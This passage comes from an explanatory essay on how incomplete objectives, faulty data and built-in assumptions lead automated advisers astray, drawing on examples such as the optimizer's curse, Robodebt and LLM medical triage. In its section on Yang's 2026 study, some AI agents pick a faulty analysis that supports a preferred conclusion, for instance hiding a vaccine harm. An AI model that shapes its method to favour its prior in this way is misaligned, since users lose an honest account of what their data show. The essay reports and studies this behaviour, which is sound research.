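Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the system is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so raises the proxy. The person builds the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. Small improvements in the proxy then improve the true objective too, and the person can repeat the process with an updated proxy. For the household, the first 10,000 spent on the house adds 2 to the value and subtracts 0.25 by lowering savings, so spending is a good proxy at first. At 20,000 the two effects are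 equal, and the household should stop. The improvement is guaranteed only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

Combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome. At each stage, the proxy contains the attributes with the most and least value per unit of resources, and the system leaves the others alone. These proofs assume that *U* and *C* have a smooth shape without separate peaks or valleys, and that the person can tell at every stage which attributes matter most, which would require already knowing a good deal about what the original objective had left out.

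### Objectives that are almost right

Leaving out an attribute is only one way to get an objective wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Neth, who found the earlier model insightful but objected that a proxy may include every attribute and still oversimplify how they combine. The paper examines how close a proxy must be to the true objective to rule out disaster. It defines a proxy as catastrophic if optimising it strongly enough reduces the true value to its lowest possible level, whatever method the optimiser uses.

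With a finite number of outcomes, one wrong value in a proxy objective can be enough to cause a catastrophe. In one railway example, a system controls two switches, which together have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy that values the crash at 1 and the other settings correctly is right about three-quarters of the outcomes, but an optimiser will choose the crash. If people consider no outcome perfect, some catastrophic proxy will pass any test that allows one wrong value. The test can be looser if some outcomes are already perfect. With 100 perfect outcomes among 1,000, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about at least 101, provided that people assign at least three different values.

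When outcomes vary continuously, making the test stricter never rules out every catastrophic proxy. Suppose a proxy passes if it differs from the true objective by more than 0.01 on fewer than one in a million sampled outcomes. Cross and colleagues construct a proxy by adding a thin spike to the true objective at the worst outcome, so that this outcome scores highest. They can make the spike thin enough for the proxy to pass, but a sufficiently strong optimiser still reaches the worst outcome.

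This proves that a catastrophic proxy exists but doesn't show how likely anyone is to produce one. Cross and colleagues call their construction "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces, which their model doesn't include.

Their result about trade-offs is more relevant to ordinary advice because it doesn't depend on a spike. The proxy includes every attribute and rises with each of them, but may weigh them differently from the true objective. An outcome is efficient if raising any attribute would require lowering another. If the range of possible outcomes is bounded, some proxy of this kind will drive the true value to *η* or below exactly when at least one efficient outcome is worth *η* or less.

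For example, suppose the household does mention its savings, and the adviser counts each coin spent on the house as worth two in the bank. The proxy is now 2*h* + *s*. Since *h* + *s* = 4, this equals 4 + *h*, so the adviser still recommends the largest renovation the household can finance. If the bank will lend 60,000, that plan is worth −246. Using a fixed exchange rate is an easy mistake, and at first the rate understates how much the household gains from spending on the house.

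### One-off advice

A request for a single recommendation usually meets several of the theorem's conditions. It leaves out some of what the person cares about, money or time is limited, and most good things bring diminishing returns. But the adviser chooses once, often from a short list, and the person can refuse. The theorem doesn't predict whether there will be a loss in such a case, or how large it will be.

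If the household asks an adviser to choose among renovations costing 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, the adviser picks the most expensive. The regret is 0.5, and the household is still better off than with no renovation. If the adviser adds a 100,000 renovation on credit to the list, the regret rises to 254. Adding options cannot hurt the household when the objective is right, but it can do great harm when the objective is incomplete. Finding out whether more capable advisers make larger errors in practice would require experiments that vary capability under a faulty objective.

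Being able to refuse advice helps only if the person can see the omitted attribute. A household can see a debt of 60,000 in the plan and object. The hospital's doctors had information from their patients' records but still corrected little of the algorithm's error.

Repeated requests can make one-off advice more like the process in the theorem. Suppose the household asks three times for another improvement costing 20,000 and never mentions its savings. The first renovation raises the value from 5.75 to 8, the second brings it back to 5.75, and the third lowers it to −6.1.

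## How do errors in the input data reach the recommendation?

An adviser with a complete list of options and the right objective can still recommend the wrong option if its data are faulty. The data may contain random or systematic errors, or they may lack a fact that matters. Each fault affects the choice differently, and collecting more data fixes only the random errors.

### Random errors, systematic errors and missing information

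Random errors fall in both directions and tend to cancel out as records accumulate, but a systematic error pushes every estimate the same way, so adding more records does not remove it.

The flood town should buy sandbags if the chance of a flood is between 0.1 and 0.3. The true chance is 0.2, but the town has to estimate it by counting the floods in its archive. If the archive is complete, the only error is random, because some periods happen to have more floods than others. If the archive has lost three-quarters of its flood records at random, the estimate will centre on 0.05. The table shows how often the town would make the wrong choice, which costs it 1 million each time.

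| Archive | 20 seasons | 100 seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16% | 1% |
| Three-quarters of flood records lost | 74% | 97% |

The longer record almost eliminates the mistake if the archive is complete, but makes it almost certain if the archive is damaged, because there is less random variation to offset the bias. An adviser that calculated its margin of error from the number of seasons would also state the wrong answer with more confidence.

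Missing information can lead to bad advice even when every figure is accurate. Suppose two towns share a regional flood record. One floods in 5% of seasons and the other in 35%, so the record gives an average of 20%. An adviser that doesn't know which town it is advising will recommend sandbags to both. But the safer town should do nothing, at an expected cost of 1 million instead of 1.5 million, and the other should build the wall, at 4 million instead of 4.5 million. Following the advice therefore adds 0.5 million to each town's expected cost. A longer regional record wouldn't prevent this, because the adviser still wouldn't know which town it was advising.

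When an adviser estimates several quantities at once, the most accurate estimates don't always lead to the best choice. Bennouna, Amin and colleagues' *Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization* (2024) gives an example in which three options have true costs of 1, 2 and 2. One model estimates them at 10, 1.1 and 1, and another at 1, 3 and 100. The first model is much closer to the truth by the usual measure of distance (9.1 against 98), but it makes the third option look cheapest, and choosing that option costs 1 more than the best choice (a regret of 1). The second model greatly overestimates the cost of the third option but still picks the first, which is the cheapest.

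A developer could instead train the model to minimise the loss from the resulting decisions. Bennouna and colleagues cite evidence that this tends to work better than training for accuracy when none of the candidate models can represent the truth, but worse when one of them can.

A language model may also take the wrong figure from a correct table. The first irrelevant columns that Liu and colleagues added to their optimisation problems made little difference to scores, but scores fell when the added columns were close in meaning to the right ones. When models had to forecast a missing figure, their forecasts were often close to the true value. Forecasting errors alone could not explain the low scores, and some models forecast the figure correctly but then failed to use it in the program.

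### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Random errors may average out across all the options, but not for the option an adviser recommends, because an option is more likely to come first if its error is in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that we should therefore expect the chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

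Let *V*(*a*) be the true value of option *a* and *X*(*a*) its estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so E[*X*(*a*)] = *V*(*a*) for every option. Let *r* be the option with the highest estimate, which the adviser recommends, and *b* the option that is really best. Then

E[*X*(*r*)] ≥ E[*X*(*b*)] = *V*(*b*) ≥ E[*V*(*r*)].

The first step holds because *r* always has the highest estimate, and the last because no option is worth more than *b*. The expected disappointment, E[*X*(*r*) − *V*(*r*)], is therefore never negative. It is positive if there is any chance that another option's estimate will exceed *b*'s.

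Suppose a company asks an adviser to choose among ten equally good suppliers. Each has a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high unless all ten fall below 0, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The chance that the highest estimate is no more than *x* is Φ(*x*)¹⁰, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single estimate is no more than *x*. The mean of that distribution is about 1.54, so if the adviser picks the supplier with the highest estimate, that supplier will fall short of its estimate by about 1.54 standard deviations on average. With three suppliers, the average shortfall would be 0.85.

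The regret in this example is zero, because the company could not have chosen a better supplier. The overestimate becomes harmful when the company compares it with an option whose value it knows more precisely. If its present supplier is worth exactly 1, at least one of the ten new suppliers will look better 82% of the time, and the company will lose 1 by switching.

Disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because errors are then less likely to determine which option ranks first. The next table covers three options with the same kind of error and equal gaps between their true values.

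| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). A mistake in their simulation had made most of the original disappointment figures too low. For a gap of 1, the original figure was 0.22 instead of 0.54.

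Companies that run many online experiments also overestimate the effects of the changes they select if they use the same results to choose the best changes and to measure their effects. Mudd and colleagues (2025) report that the overestimate is larger when the experiments have more random variation, the selection threshold is higher, or the true effect is smaller.

### Shrinking the estimates

The usual correction combines each estimate with a prior, which describes how the true values of such options are spread before anyone looks at the estimates. Suppose those values follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*, and the error in an estimate has standard deviation *σ*. The corrected estimate is

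*m* + *k*(*X* − *m*), where *k* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

This shrinks every estimate towards *m*, and the noisier ones more. The ten equally good suppliers have *τ* = 0, so *k* = 0 and every corrected estimate is 0. The company then has no reason to leave a supplier worth 1.

If the suppliers' true values vary as much as the errors, with *τ* = *σ* = 1, the highest of the ten estimates averages 2.18, but the supplier with that estimate is worth 1.09 on average. Since *k* is one half, the corrected estimate also averages 1.09, and the expected disappointment is zero. This works because the corrected estimate is the option's expected value given the estimates, and choosing an option using those estimates adds no information about its value.

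Shrinking estimates with a common prior lowers expectations without changing the ranking when all the estimates are equally noisy, but it can change the ranking when some are noisier than others. Suppose the flood town is considering two drainage schemes, and comparable schemes have saved 1 million on average, with a standard deviation of 1 million.

| Scheme | Estimated saving | Standard deviation of the error | *k* | Corrected saving |
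|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.8 | 1.4 million |
| Untested | 2.5 million | 2 million | 0.2 | 1.3 million |

The untested scheme has the higher estimate, but the well-tested one is the better choice.

That conclusion depends on the prior. If comparable schemes vary by 2 million instead of 1 million, the corrected savings become 1.47 million and 1.75 million, and the town should choose the untested scheme. The town should also choose it if comparable schemes save 2 million on average, because the corrected savings are then 1.6 million and 2.1 million. The town therefore has to decide which past schemes are comparable, and a flawed assumption about this can reverse the recommendation. It must also know how large the errors are. The formula assumes that they average zero, so it will not properly correct a manufacturer's habit of overstating savings.

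According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method can estimate the prior's average and spread from the options themselves, but ten noisy estimates give only a rough idea of that spread. Mudd and colleagues use a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to make the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

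### Why optimised plans are fragile

Errors in the data can also make a plan break rules it was supposed to obey. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied this in 90 problems from NETLIB, a well-known collection of linear programs. In a linear program, the objective is a weighted sum of the decision variables, and the constraints set limits on other such sums. The best plan normally reaches some of these limits, because they stop it from improving further. A small error in one of those constraints can therefore make the plan violate it.

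In *Robust optimization* (2002), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe solving each problem with a commercial solver and keeping the resulting plan fixed. They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and rechecked the constraints. They left alone the coefficients in equality constraints and any simple fractions, which were probably exact. The rest were numbers such as 8.598819, which usually come from measurements or forecasts and are unlikely to be right to the last digit.

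In 13 of the 90 problems, the plan now violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the constraint's right-hand side, which is the limit it sets. In six of those 13, the violation was more than 100%, according to Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski's book *Robust Optimization* (2009).

The book examines one constraint from PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. The constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. In the solver's plan, this sum is a single term of 104,958 minus other terms that total about 104,935. Only those other terms have uncertain coefficients, but a 0.1% error in all of them can change the sum by 105, about 450% of the required value. When the errors are random and at most 0.1%, the plan violates the constraint half the time, and the average violation is 125% of the required value.

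These percentages can make a violation look worse than it is. A shortfall of 105 is large compared with 23.4 but tiny compared with the quantities in the sum, and whether it matters depends on what the constraint is for. Most of the 90 plans also stayed below the 50% threshold. But users can't tell from the solver's ordinary output which plans are fragile.

In another example from the 2002 paper, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna made of 40 rings, which had to be sensitive in one range of directions and as insensitive as possible in another. The optimal design had an unwanted sensitivity of 0.018, on a scale where the wanted sensitivity was between 0.9 and 1. They then gave the setting of each ring a random error of up to 0.1%. In 100 trials, the unwanted sensitivity rose to between 97 and 536, which made the antenna useless. A design that allowed for such errors in advance kept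 the unwanted sensitivity at about 0.065 with or without them, less than 0.05 above what the optimal design achieved without errors.

### What people tell a language model

A language model that gives personal advice depends on the user for most of its data about the case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

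The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. Each group supplied 600 responses. For comparison, the researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

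| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care.

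Omitted information explains part of the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message contained only some of the facts needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to judge which details to mention, and someone without medical training may not know which ones matter.

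But much of the loss occurred after the model had answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of the conversations, depending on the model, about twice as often as the participants named one in their final answers. A typical conversation contained about two suggested conditions, only about a third of which were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

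The models chose the wrong level of care 43.7% of the time even when given the full scenario, so complete information alone would not have made their advice reliable. The participants also weren't ill, and a real patient might describe the symptoms more carefully or fail to notice one that the scenario had spelled out.

Doctors deal with incomplete descriptions by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. It also describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the input had a systematic error. When the prompt mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms, the recommendation in borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care.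 The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, on written medical cases. When the models answered in their own words, they recommended an acceptable level of care in 84.7% of the cases that included objective data and 72.6% of those that gave only symptoms. With objective data, most mistakes were too cautious (76 recommendations were too urgent and 34 were not urgent enough). With symptoms alone, 94 were too urgent and 103 were not urgent enough. No human users took part, so the study did not test whether the models would get the missing facts from a patient.

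## How do human assumptions get built into automated decision systems?

Before an automated system can advise anyone, people must choose what it will predict, which rules it will apply and which records it will learn from. They base these choices on beliefs about the world, some of which are wrong. A caseworker with a false belief makes mistakes only in her own cases, and may drop the belief when a case contradicts it. Once the belief is built into a system, it affects every case until someone changes the system. Language models also contain assumptions, learned in training, that nobody chose for the task.

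### Turning a goal into a prediction

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how a company's goal changed as its staff tried to turn it into a prediction. One of the researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews there. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had poor credit, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

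Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer stocked the car the person wanted. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, but they could not measure that directly with CarCorp's data, so they twice replaced that criterion with one closer to what the data contained.

| Definition of a good lead | Why the team adopted it | What has to be true for it to work |
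|---|---|---|
| The dealer is likely to finance this person | Financing leads to a sale | Past approvals show whom a dealer will finance |
| The person has a high credit score | Few dealers shared their decisions | Dealers decide mainly by credit score |
| The score is above 500 | Suppliers gave scores in overlapping ranges | One cut-off suits every dealer |

CarCorp had credit scores for only about 10% of its leads, so the team planned to predict the rest. Even the known scores came as ranges that differed between suppliers. One might use 376–425 where another used 401–450. "Never realistic, but we pay money, and we have this data," a business analyst said. The team used a cut-off of 500, which came from market research and industry word of mouth. This cut-off made the work easier because most of the overlaps between ranges no longer mattered.

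Many leads scored between 476 and 525, a range that spans the cut-off, and the best model was little better than chance at separating those above the cut-off from those below it. Free public data didn't help. The team decided against buying credit data because it would have had to pay before finding out whether the data helped. The company halted the project two months later, so the cut-off never affected a borrower.

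The change in definition could have affected many buyers. Suppose a buyer has a credit score of 480 and a local dealer has often financed people like him. Under the first definition, CarCorp would probably have sent his details to that dealer, but under the last it would have sent them to nobody. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the first definition was fairer, since it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while the last definition's cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook. The team never discussed either effect. It chose its definitions based on the data it had and what it could predict, much as the makers of the hospital algorithm used costs to stand for illness.

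When the analyst explained why the project had failed, he said it was hard to tell one low credit score from another, and no longer mentioned that it was hard to say what a good lead was. Passi and Barocas describe one project in detail, but they report seeing similar changes in several others at the company.

### A rule that assumed steady earnings

A false assumption can do great harm even in a system with no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, that used division as its central calculation to recover welfare benefits the government believed it had overpaid.

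A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, which could be the whole financial year. According to the public inquiry's report on the scheme, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), the system divided that pay evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the average was more than a person could earn on full benefit, the system treated the difference in benefit as a debt.

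Suppose someone earns 2,600 dollars in each of 10 fortnights and nothing in the other 16, and claims a benefit only in those 16. Her earnings total 26,000 dollars, so the system treats her as earning 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also, for illustration, that the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
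|---|---|---|
| Income in a fortnight without work | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due for that fortnight | 600 | 200 |
| Benefit due for all 16 fortnights | 9,600 | 3,200 |

She received 9,600 dollars and was entitled to all of it, but the system calculates that she owes 6,400. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty of 640 dollars. Checking her annual income would not reveal the mistake, because the figure of 26,000 dollars is correct.

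The assumption is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have been harmless in this example if she had worked her 10 fortnights consecutively and her employer had recorded the dates, because the system often averaged income over the employment period the employer gave. But many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially unlikely to have steady earnings, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

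Before Robodebt, the welfare department had compared its files with tax records for years, but a mismatch only prompted a review. Staff examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payments. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and it treated averaged income as proof unless the person could disprove it.

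That relied on further assumptions about how people would respond. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so averaging was likely to decide most cases. Some letters went to old addresses. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the reviews went back up to five years. Some people logged on and confirmed that the annual figure was right, without any warning that the system would average it.

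Officials had known about the problem with averaging from the start. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that the law required using actual fortnightly income, and a proposal to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. By early March, the version prepared for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. It falsely stated that the scheme would not change how the department assessed income, and it left out averaging, so anyone who relied on it could not examine the assumption.

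The Australian government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put these debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million. These totals don't show how much people actually owed, because averaging could not establish that.

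The judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Two years later, the inquiry reported dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the inquiry's finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

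The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

The inquiry, formally the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended that departments document the basis for the assumptions and data behind such savings measures, and give that documentation to the finance department for testing. It also recommended that the government let independent experts examine its automated rules. An outside expert would probably have spotted the averaging quickly. Documentation alone might have achieved less, because the lawyers had already put their objection in writing.

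### Records of past decisions

A system that learns from records can also pick up the effects of decisions made by the people who created those records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) discusses a well-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

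The records correctly showed that pneumonia patients with asthma died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients, but this was because their treatment worked so well. Doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma, so they admitted these patients and often sent them straight to intensive care.

For example, suppose that doctors send all patients with asthma to intensive care, where 5% die, but that 20% would die if treated at home. Among the other patients, 10% die. The records then show a risk of 5% with asthma and 10% without it. A hospital that used these figures to decide whom to send home would start with the patients with asthma, and their death rate would rise from 5% to 20%. Zhang and Coston found that language models overlooked this decision dependency when writing prediction code.

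The researchers caught the mistake because they could read the rules this model had learned. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided against using it on patients because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues propose models that graph each feature's effect so that doctors can inspect and correct it. This depends on doctors recognizing when a pattern in the data is misleading. They knew that asthma was dangerous, but they might not notice a misleading pattern in a less familiar condition.

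Arrest records have a similar problem when a system uses them to measure crime. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests will overestimate how much crime that group commits. Passi and Barocas note that developers usually test a model on records produced in the same way, so the test measures how well the model predicts arrests and can't reveal the error.

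### Objections to deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that problems like these are common to a whole class of systems, which they call "predictive optimization". These systems use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Courts, for example, use them to help decide who waits for trial in jail.

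One of their seven objections is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as with the pneumonia model. Another is that the outcome in the data may differ from the one the institution cares about. The people in the data may differ from those the system will judge, and some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. If a system works worse for one group, adjusting the algorithm may not fix the disparity. People may also learn to improve their scores without changing the outcome the scores are supposed to predict.

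The remaining objection is that people need a real chance to challenge a decision, but handling challenges takes staff, and saving staff is often the reason for automating. Robodebt was outside the definition because it estimated past income, but it had the same conflict. Its savings depended on keeping officials out of the process, and its designers deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters.

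Wang and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to use such a system should first have to answer the objections to it. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) turn similar concerns into questions for an organisation to discuss when it considers a predictive tool. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) applies a stricter standard to COMPAS, a risk score used by American judges. It argues that providers of decision support must actively look for counterarguments, and treats the score as illegitimate because relevant criticisms of its hidden assumptions went unanswered.

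Defenders of prediction can reply that judges, doctors and loan officers also make assumptions, which they seldom state and may not be aware of. They can also point to a long series of studies comparing human predictions with statistical ones. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of this research in mental health and found that, in the most rigorous group of studies, statistical methods were about 13% more accurate than clinicians. This work still features in the debate, for example in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025).

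These studies give good reason not to assume that a human decision would have been better. But they compare how well humans and models predict an outcome chosen in advance, so they can't show whether it was the right outcome to predict. Even if CarCorp's model had predicted credit scores perfectly, the cut-off of 500 would have excluded buyers whom dealers were willing to finance.

The comparison also depends on what the system replaces. The studies of clinicians mostly compare people and formulas making the same prediction. Under Robodebt, a rule that used only a person's total pay replaced officials who could ask an employer for the actual payments. The officials had sometimes used averaging too, but in limited circumstances and often after the person had agreed that the average was accurate.

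### Prior beliefs in language models

An AI agent analysing data may rely on beliefs that the user never supplied. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested this by giving four agents the same numbers with different descriptions. The agents could write code, choose methods and draw their own conclusions.

Yang first measured each agent's prior beliefs by repeatedly asking it which of two claims was more likely. He then created artificial datasets with known answers. In the medical task, for example, an agent received 20,000 patient records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were the same whether the exposure was alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "X".

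| Question | Description the agents found less likely | Description they found more likely | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the exposure cause throat cancer? | COVID-19 vaccination | Alcohol | Odds ratio of 1.8–1.9 |
| Did manipulation change the election margin by more than 0.5 points? | United States, 2024 | Venezuela, 2024 | 0.9 points |
| Is the attacker's chance of decisive success above 0.5? | China against Taiwan | Turkey against Cyprus | 0.58 |

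An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the exposure made no difference, so the right answer to every question is yes. Across the 1,800 runs, the agents said yes most often under the description they found more likely and least often under the other, with the unnamed versions in between. The largest gaps were in medicine, where GLM-5.2 answered yes in 100% of its runs when asked whether alcohol caused cancer, but in only 12% when asked whether vaccination did.

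Reaching different conclusions from the same numbers isn't always a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after seeing the evidence are

odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose the ratio in brackets is 5. A claim with a prior probability of 50% rises to 83%, but one that starts at 10% rises only to 36%. There is strong outside evidence that alcohol causes throat cancer, so an analyst could reasonably require more proof for vaccination. But users who want to know what one dataset shows may not realise that the answer also includes the agent's prior belief.

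An agent that changes its method to get the answer it expected is harder to defend. The medical records included clinic visits and medication from after the exposure. Since the exposure could have affected both, a correct analysis of its total effect should not adjust for them. In the main dataset, adjusting for them made a real harm look smaller. Yang also built a dataset in which the exposure had no effect, and the same adjustment made it look dangerous. The table shows how often each agent chose the faulty analysis as its final answer.

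| Agent | Real harm, alcohol | Real harm, vaccine | No harm, alcohol | No harm, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Gemini used the faulty analysis more often for the vaccine when it hid a harm, and more often for alcohol when it made a harm appear. If they had simply believed that vaccines and alcohol called for different methods, they should have preferred the same method for each in both datasets. Claude used the faulty analysis far more for the vaccine in the first dataset but never in the second, so its final choices don't show the full reversal. But it kept working longer after an unwelcome result. In the first dataset, after running the correct analysis, it issued an average of 4.5 further commands for the vaccine and 1.1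 for alcohol.

Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, selecting or interpreting evidence to support a preferred conclusion. He cites research that found the same tendency in human analysts, but his experiment had no human group, so it can't show whether the agents are more or less prone to it than people.

A clearer specification reduced the effect. When Yang told GLM-5.2 that he wanted the total causal effect, the gap between alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 to 72 percentage points. When he also marked the visits and medication as coming after the exposure, the gap fell to 54. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same yes-or-no answers under every description in medicine and geopolitics, although the description still affected its answers about elections. In its reasoning, it often applied one fixed method regardless of the intermediate results, so the tendency isn't inevitable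 in a capable agent.

### Human ordering mistakes in language models

Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may also pick up common human mistakes. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, looked for one such mistake in a standard stock-ordering problem, where a shop has to order goods before it knows how much customers will want, and anything left over is worthless.

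Each unit costs *c* and sells for *p*. The shop should keep adding units until the chance of selling the next one falls to *c*/*p*, because beyond that point another unit's expected income is less than its cost. In the experiment, the price was 12 and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. At a cost of 3, the shop should stop when the chance of a sale is 25%, which means ordering 225. At a cost of 9, it should stop at 75%, which means ordering 75.

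People usually order too few high-profit products and too many low-profit ones. Liu, Chen and Zhong had three language models play 15 ordering rounds at a time, with feedback after each round, and repeated every condition 10 times. They compared the models' average orders with Schweitzer and Cachon's 2000 results for human participants.

| Cost per unit | Best order | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B |
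|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 225 | 177 | 182 | 176 | 148 |
| 9 | 75 | 134 | 175 | 169 | 158 |

At the higher cost, GPT-4 ordered an average of 100 units too many, compared with 59 for people. The best order earns an average of about 114 a round. People's average order of 134 earns about 46, while GPT-4's average order of 175 loses about 84. At the lower cost, GPT-4's error was slightly smaller than people's.

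The usual explanation for the human mistake is that people start from average demand, here about 150, and don't move far enough towards the best order. This fits the human figure of 134, but it can't fully explain the models' orders at the higher cost, which were all above 150 even though the best order was below average. The models' written reasoning often justified these orders by pointing to sales that might be lost with smaller ones. The models therefore erred in the same direction as people, but probably not for exactly the same reason.

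The models also reacted more to the previous round than people did, although they had the range of demand and one round's demand did not help predict the next. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand every time its previous order had been far off. People did so 16.5% of the time and usually kept their order the same.

Giving the models the formula removed most of the error in a further test by Liu, Chen and Zhong, who also raised demand to between 901 and 1,200 so that any sensible order would make a profit. GPT-4's average orders were 13 units too low at the lower cost and 5 too high at the higher one, or about 1% off. In some rounds it calculated the right order and then changed it to reduce a risk that didn't exist. GPT-4o was almost exactly right, but LLaMA-8B still ordered 123 too few at the lower cost.

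All three models are now old. *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, an undated article from the business school at one researcher's university, CUHK, reports that the team has since found biases in newer models too, sometimes with different causes. The article gives no figures for these biases.

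## Does a more capable adviser make specification errors worse?

A more capable adviser may make a specification error more harmful, leave its effect unchanged or remove it, depending on which of three abilities has improved. Prediction means estimating how each option will score on the measure the adviser uses. Search means finding and comparing more options. Understanding of intent means working out what the person wants when the request leaves some of it out.

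When the household left its savings out of its request for a renovation, adding a 100,000 renovation bought on credit to the adviser's list raised the regret from 0.5 to 254. An adviser that searches more widely can find such an option. Better prediction makes no difference, because the adviser already has the cost of each renovation and ranks them by cost alone. Because few households want to spend everything they own, an adviser with a better understanding of intent would ask about savings or recommend something near 20,000.

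New models often improve at all three together, so comparing an old model with a new one shows only the net effect.

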